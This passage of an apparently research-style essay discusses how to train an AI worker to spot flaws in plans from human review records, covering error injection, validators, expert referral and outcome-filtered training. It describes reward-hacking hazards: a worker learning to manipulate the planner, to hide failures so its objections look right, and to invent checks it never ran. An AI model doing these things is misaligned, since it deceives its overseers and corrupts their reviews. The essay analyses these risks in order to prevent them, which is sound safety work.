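The editor needs to know which cues to leave unchanged. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train reward models, which score answers to questions, without listing those cues. A language model lists the qualities that matter, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also learns to give equal scores to two answers paired with an unrelated question, because neither answers the question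 and only incidental differences remain. This improved average accuracy on a standard benchmark by up to 5.4%. A worker could similarly train on one flawed plan written in several styles, with the same objection each time. But if the language model leaves the order of steps off its list of qualities, none of the worker's training pairs will cover it.

Training on planted flaws may also prepare a model poorly for finding natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted errors into worked solutions to multiplication problems and small sudokus, then trained small models to admit and correct each error. A Gemma model then recognised 83% of planted multiplication errors, but only 20% of natural errors made by a version of the same model without this training. A Qwen model recognised 94% of planted sudoku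 errors but only 8% of natural ones. Its gap on multiplication was smaller, with 100% of planted errors recognised and 78% of natural ones.

The multiplication errors weren't a new kind of error for the Gemma model. For 99 of 100 natural errors, the program that planted errors produced exactly the same one at least once in 10,000 attempts. Perhaps a random error looks out of place, while a model's own error is by definition a plausible output for that model at that point. If so, a worker built on the same model as the planner would be most likely to miss the planner's errors. Wu and colleagues conclude that supervised training on errors must either use errors that essentially match those a model really makes or provide much richer information. Their models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so a large worker may do better.

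The team can therefore make training pairs the same way it makes test pairs, by fixing the new planner's natural flaws with minimal edits. *RePair* (2026) describes this approach for search models, pairing each wrongly retrieved document with a minimally corrected version.

Another approach makes planted flaws more realistic by carrying their consequences through the rest of the text. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) corrupt one step of a logical argument that a program has proved correct. The program confirms that the corrupted step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, then recalculates all later steps as if it were true. The result resembles the mistakes that Zhou and colleagues found in strong authors' work, where everything after the error is consistent. In a plan, the editor could add a nightly backup that doesn't exist and adjust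 every later step to rely on it.

Models trained on these pairs became better at selecting sound arguments, but the ability transferred weakly to mathematics. On ProcessBench, the average score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100. The model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels scored 56.5 on the same benchmark, although it started from a different base model. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates limit the variety of errors. Pairs seem most useful as an addition to human records, for flaws the team already knows how to describe. Training on them doesn't depend on outcomes, because the editor knows which version is flawed before anyone carries out the plan.

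### Recording what the reviewer checked

An objection such as "swap steps 4 and 5" leaves out how the reviewer found the flaw. She may have noted that deleting the old copy is safe only if somebody has checked the new one, and then looked for that check. If the record includes these steps, the imitator can learn a procedure that works for plans in any style. Relying on cues such as rushed wording also becomes less effective, because they don't predict what she will check or what she will find.

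Fact-checkers already keep records of this kind. *Generating Grounded Responses to Counter Misinformation via Learning Efficient Fine-Grained Critiques* (2025) uses articles that contain a claim, the evidence about it, a verdict and an explanation. The training data pairs sound explanations with the evidence and adds faulty versions with changed numbers or names, or a different topic. The model therefore has the evidence available when it learns to judge an explanation.

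The best-known result on learning from critiques, *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025), is less relevant to flaw detection than its title suggests. It contrasts learning to critique with learning to imitate correct answers, but its own method is also imitation learning, since it raises the probability of a recorded critique given a question and an answer. GPT-4o, rather than people, wrote the critiques of 50,000 answers, mostly about mathematics, and judged about 44% of the answers wrong.

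A Qwen model trained on these critiques scored an average of 57.1% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 50.4% for the same model trained to copy GPT-4o's answers. Training on shorter critiques still gave 55.2%, so longer texts don't explain all of the improvement. This suggests that copying reasoned criticism can teach a model about the subject as well as about phrasing. But Wang and colleagues tested how well the model solved problems, not how well it found flaws in someone else's work. They also examined 50 of the critiques and found inaccuracies in about a fifth.

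None of these experiments compares a worker trained on full checks with one trained only on final comments. The worker might also learn to report a check without making it. If the records often include sentences like "I looked at the server schedule, and this machine shuts down next month", a worker without access to the schedule may learn to invent them. Reviewers would have to spend extra time on every record, and what they write may not match how they found the flaw. Software could log which files they opened, which would take less of their time and be harder to embellish.

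The checks contain no information about later results if the reviewer makes and records them before the work begins. If she adds the explanation after a failed migration, it may include evidence she couldn't have had when she read the plan.

### Running checks before objecting

A worker with access to the schedule can look up the shutdown. It could also search the copying tool's documentation, simulate the migration on invented records, or run a validator, a program that tests a plan against formal rules. One validator, VAL, checks plans written in a formal planning language. It goes through the steps in order, tracks the state they produce, and reports a step whose conditions don't hold.

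For the migration, a rule could allow the deletion of one copy only after another has passed its check. Nobody has checked the new copy before step 4, so the validator reports that step, whether a tired colleague or an AI system wrote the plan. Of all the remedies, this one depends least on who wrote the plan, at least for flaws that the rules cover.

The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models that correct themselves with models that get outside feedback, across arithmetic, common sense, planning and code. Self-correction had mixed and often negative effects, while outside or stronger feedback improved on the baseline in every case listed. In some cases, though, the outside help included a signal to stop once the answer was right, which a worker can't expect. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) cites similar findings that self-critique can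 make plans worse and that the measured gains in planning come from a sound external verifier.

Formal rules may not always be necessary. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) claims high recall for a separate judge model that criticises plans in ordinary language, without special training or formal logic. This fits the other findings if much of the benefit comes from having the plan checked by something other than the planner. But a judge model can share the planner's mistaken assumptions, while a validator misses only what its rules leave out.

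Those gaps are the main drawback. Someone has to write the rules for each kind of job and keep them up to date. Another model may have to translate a prose plan into the formal language, and could accidentally repair a flaw or introduce a new one. A worker that relies too heavily on the validator may stop reading the plan, so the team would have to train it on cases where reviewers objected even though the validator had found nothing.

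A simulation's result is evidence, not an outcome-based reward, because the worker sees it before objecting. The imitator therefore learns p(o | x, e), where e is the evidence from its tools, and the objection can't change e. However, the simulation must not touch the real servers, or the worker would be acting on the plan before anyone had approved it.

### Leaving detection to the general model

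The worker may not need the records to learn what a flaw is. A general model that wasn't trained on reviews could list a plan's possible flaws and explain each one. A second model, trained on the records, would decide which flaws are worth raising and how to phrase them. Old records might be good training data for the second model because reviewers gave colleagues fuller reasons. The first model wouldn't have learned from the records that rushed wording predicts objections, though it could have picked up a similar association elsewhere.

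The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who found that many models pointed out far more errors when told to look for them. No experiment described here separates detection from phrasing in this way, so the case for doing so rests mostly on reasoning about why it should work.

The second model could bring the old problem back. If it sees the plan, it can learn that reviewers rarely objected to tidy prose, and so discard correct findings about tidy plans. The team could show it only the findings and the damage each flaw could cause. Even then, the team can't tell from the records whether a reviewer left out a flaw because it was minor or because she never noticed it, so the model may learn to discard findings about flaws that people overlook.

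Recall also can't exceed the share of flaws the general model finds. If that model finds 60% of the flaws and the second model passes on 90% of those, the worker's recall is 54%. The worker would lose knowledge that exists only in the records, such as which of the company's tools are unreliable. The method seems most attractive when the general model is already nearly as good as the reviewers. It doesn't use later results, provided the team doesn't select the records by how the work ended.

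### Sending plans to a human

A worker could also refer a plan to an expert when its records offer little guidance. The simplest way to recognise such a plan is to measure how unusual its text is. The team trains a model on the text of the old plans, then refers a new plan to an expert if the model assigns its text a low probability.

A measure of how unusual a plan looks mostly measures its wording. If an AI planner wrote every step as a list of inputs and outputs, all its plans would look unusual, and the expert would have to read them all. Recalibrating the measure for the new format would reduce the number of referrals, but she would still be sent the plans with the oddest wording for that planner. A plan that relies on a nonexistent backup may be worded quite ordinarily. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans contain a flaw that never occurred in the records, and the expert has time to read 100 plans.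 If odd wording is unrelated to these flaws, she will see about five of the 50, as many as in a random sample.

It would be better to compare what the plans do. A converter could put them all in the same format, so that the team can compare actions, tools and the links between steps. The team could also refer a plan for review when the worker and a general model disagree about it, or when one of its steps can't be undone. The last rule would catch the early deletion however the plan was written, but it would also flag many sound plans that delete something.

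Referral takes expert time and delays the work, and the experts can miss unfamiliar flaws too. They should also review a small random sample of the plans that the worker accepted, to check what the referral rule misses. Their objections can go into the next round of training like any other reviews, without using later results.

### Keeping only the objections that proved right

Developers might wait until the work is finished and train only on objections that turned out to be right. The loss function would stay the same and contain no reward, so this looks like ordinary imitation with better data.

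Suppose reviewers of a certain kind of migration plan raised two objections equally often. In one, they asked the planner to check the new copy before deleting the old one. In the other, they asked it to replace the full comparison in step 5 with a quick count. The team counts an objection as right, and keeps it, only if step 5 then reports no errors. The copying tool often loses part of a record, so the full comparison reports no errors only 20% of the time, while the quick count reports none 80% of the time. Of every 100 objections, the team keeps 10 of the first kind and 40 of the second. An imitator that perfectly copies the kept objections will recommend the quick count 80% of the time, compared with 50% if it copied all of them.

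In general, if p(o | x) is how often objection o occurs for plan x, and k(o, x) is the share of those objections that the team keeps, the imitator moves towards

q(o | x) = p(o | x)·k(o, x) / Σₒ′ p(o′ | x)·k(o′, x)

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the same weighting, which multiplies the original frequency by the reward. If the team lets the new worker object to more plans and filters again at the same rates, the quick count's share rises to 94%, and a third round raises it to more than 98%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a closely related procedure one of the most widely used methods for training models on preferences. The procedure filters a model's outputs with a reward model and trains the model on the best ones.

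Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make the connection more precise. Let R be 1 for an objection that the team keeps and 0 for any other, and let π be the model in training. Then

E_π[R] = E_p[(π/p)·R] ≥ E_p[R·log π] + a constant

The left side is the average reward for the model's own objections, which reinforcement learning maximises. The right side is what training on the kept records maximises, apart from a constant and a scale factor. The inequality holds because u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u, as *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows. Training on the kept records therefore raises a lower bound on the average reward. One round of filtering has a milder effect than full reinforcement learning, which would lead the model to recommend the quick count every time.

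*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that even plain imitation can be written as reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the expert's text exactly, though it presents this only as a theoretical way of looking at imitation. The label "reinforcement learning" therefore doesn't settle whether a method is dangerous. What the reward depends on matters more. In plain imitation, it depends on a text that existed before the worker wrote anything, whereas the filter depends on what happened after the objection.

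A single round of training on human-written records also can only make existing objections more or less frequent, so it can't teach the worker a trick that no reviewer used. That makes it much safer than repeated rounds, where the worker's own objections become the training data and may include new ways to influence the planner.

### Labels that come from the plan itself

The team could instead keep an objection if the flaw it describes is in the plan. For example, a validator can confirm that "nobody checks the new copy before step 4" from the order of the steps. Chi and Wang label their faulty arguments in much the same way, by proving that a step doesn't follow from the ones before it.

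This is still a filter, and the formula for q still applies, but k now depends only on the plan and the objection. We can check this by asking whether the label would be the same if the planner had ignored the objection.

| The team keeps an objection if | Could the planner's response change the label? |
|---|---|
| The real migration ends well | Yes |
| A simulated planner revises the plan, and the revised plan works | Yes |
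| The original plan fails in a simulation for the reason given | No |
| A validator finds the named flaw in the original plan | No |
| A second expert confirms the flaw before the work begins | No |

Even though everything in the second row happens in a simulation, the worker could learn to manipulate the planner. Farquhar and colleagues found that a summariser learned to manipulate a frozen model when its reward depended on that model's decision.

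The last three kinds of label can arguably be treated as outcome-free because the worker can't improve them by steering anyone's later actions. A worker gains nothing by persuading the planner to do a quick count, because the validator looks only for the named flaw. The labels are also available before anyone risks the real records.

The argument against this is that the worker still learns to satisfy a check that has gaps. If the team keeps only objections that a validator can confirm, it will discard the reviewer's warning about a server the company intends to switch off, and the worker will learn to raise only provable flaws. The team can reduce this problem by removing objections that the check refutes and keeping those it can't decide, but some mistaken objections would then remain in the records.

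Later results can also affect training if they determine which plans engineers check. Suppose engineers examine a plan only after its migration has visibly failed. If an objection led to the quick count and this hid the failure, nobody examines the plan, and the objection stays in the records as if it were right. The worker then benefits from hiding errors, even though every label the engineers assigned was correct. To prevent this, the team has to check all the plans, or a random sample, with the same care regardless of how the migrations turned out.

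With that precaution, it seems reasonable to treat labels from the plan itself as outcome-free. Past failures will still shape the validator's rules, as they shape an engineer's judgment, but the worker can't gain anything by causing or concealing a particular failure.
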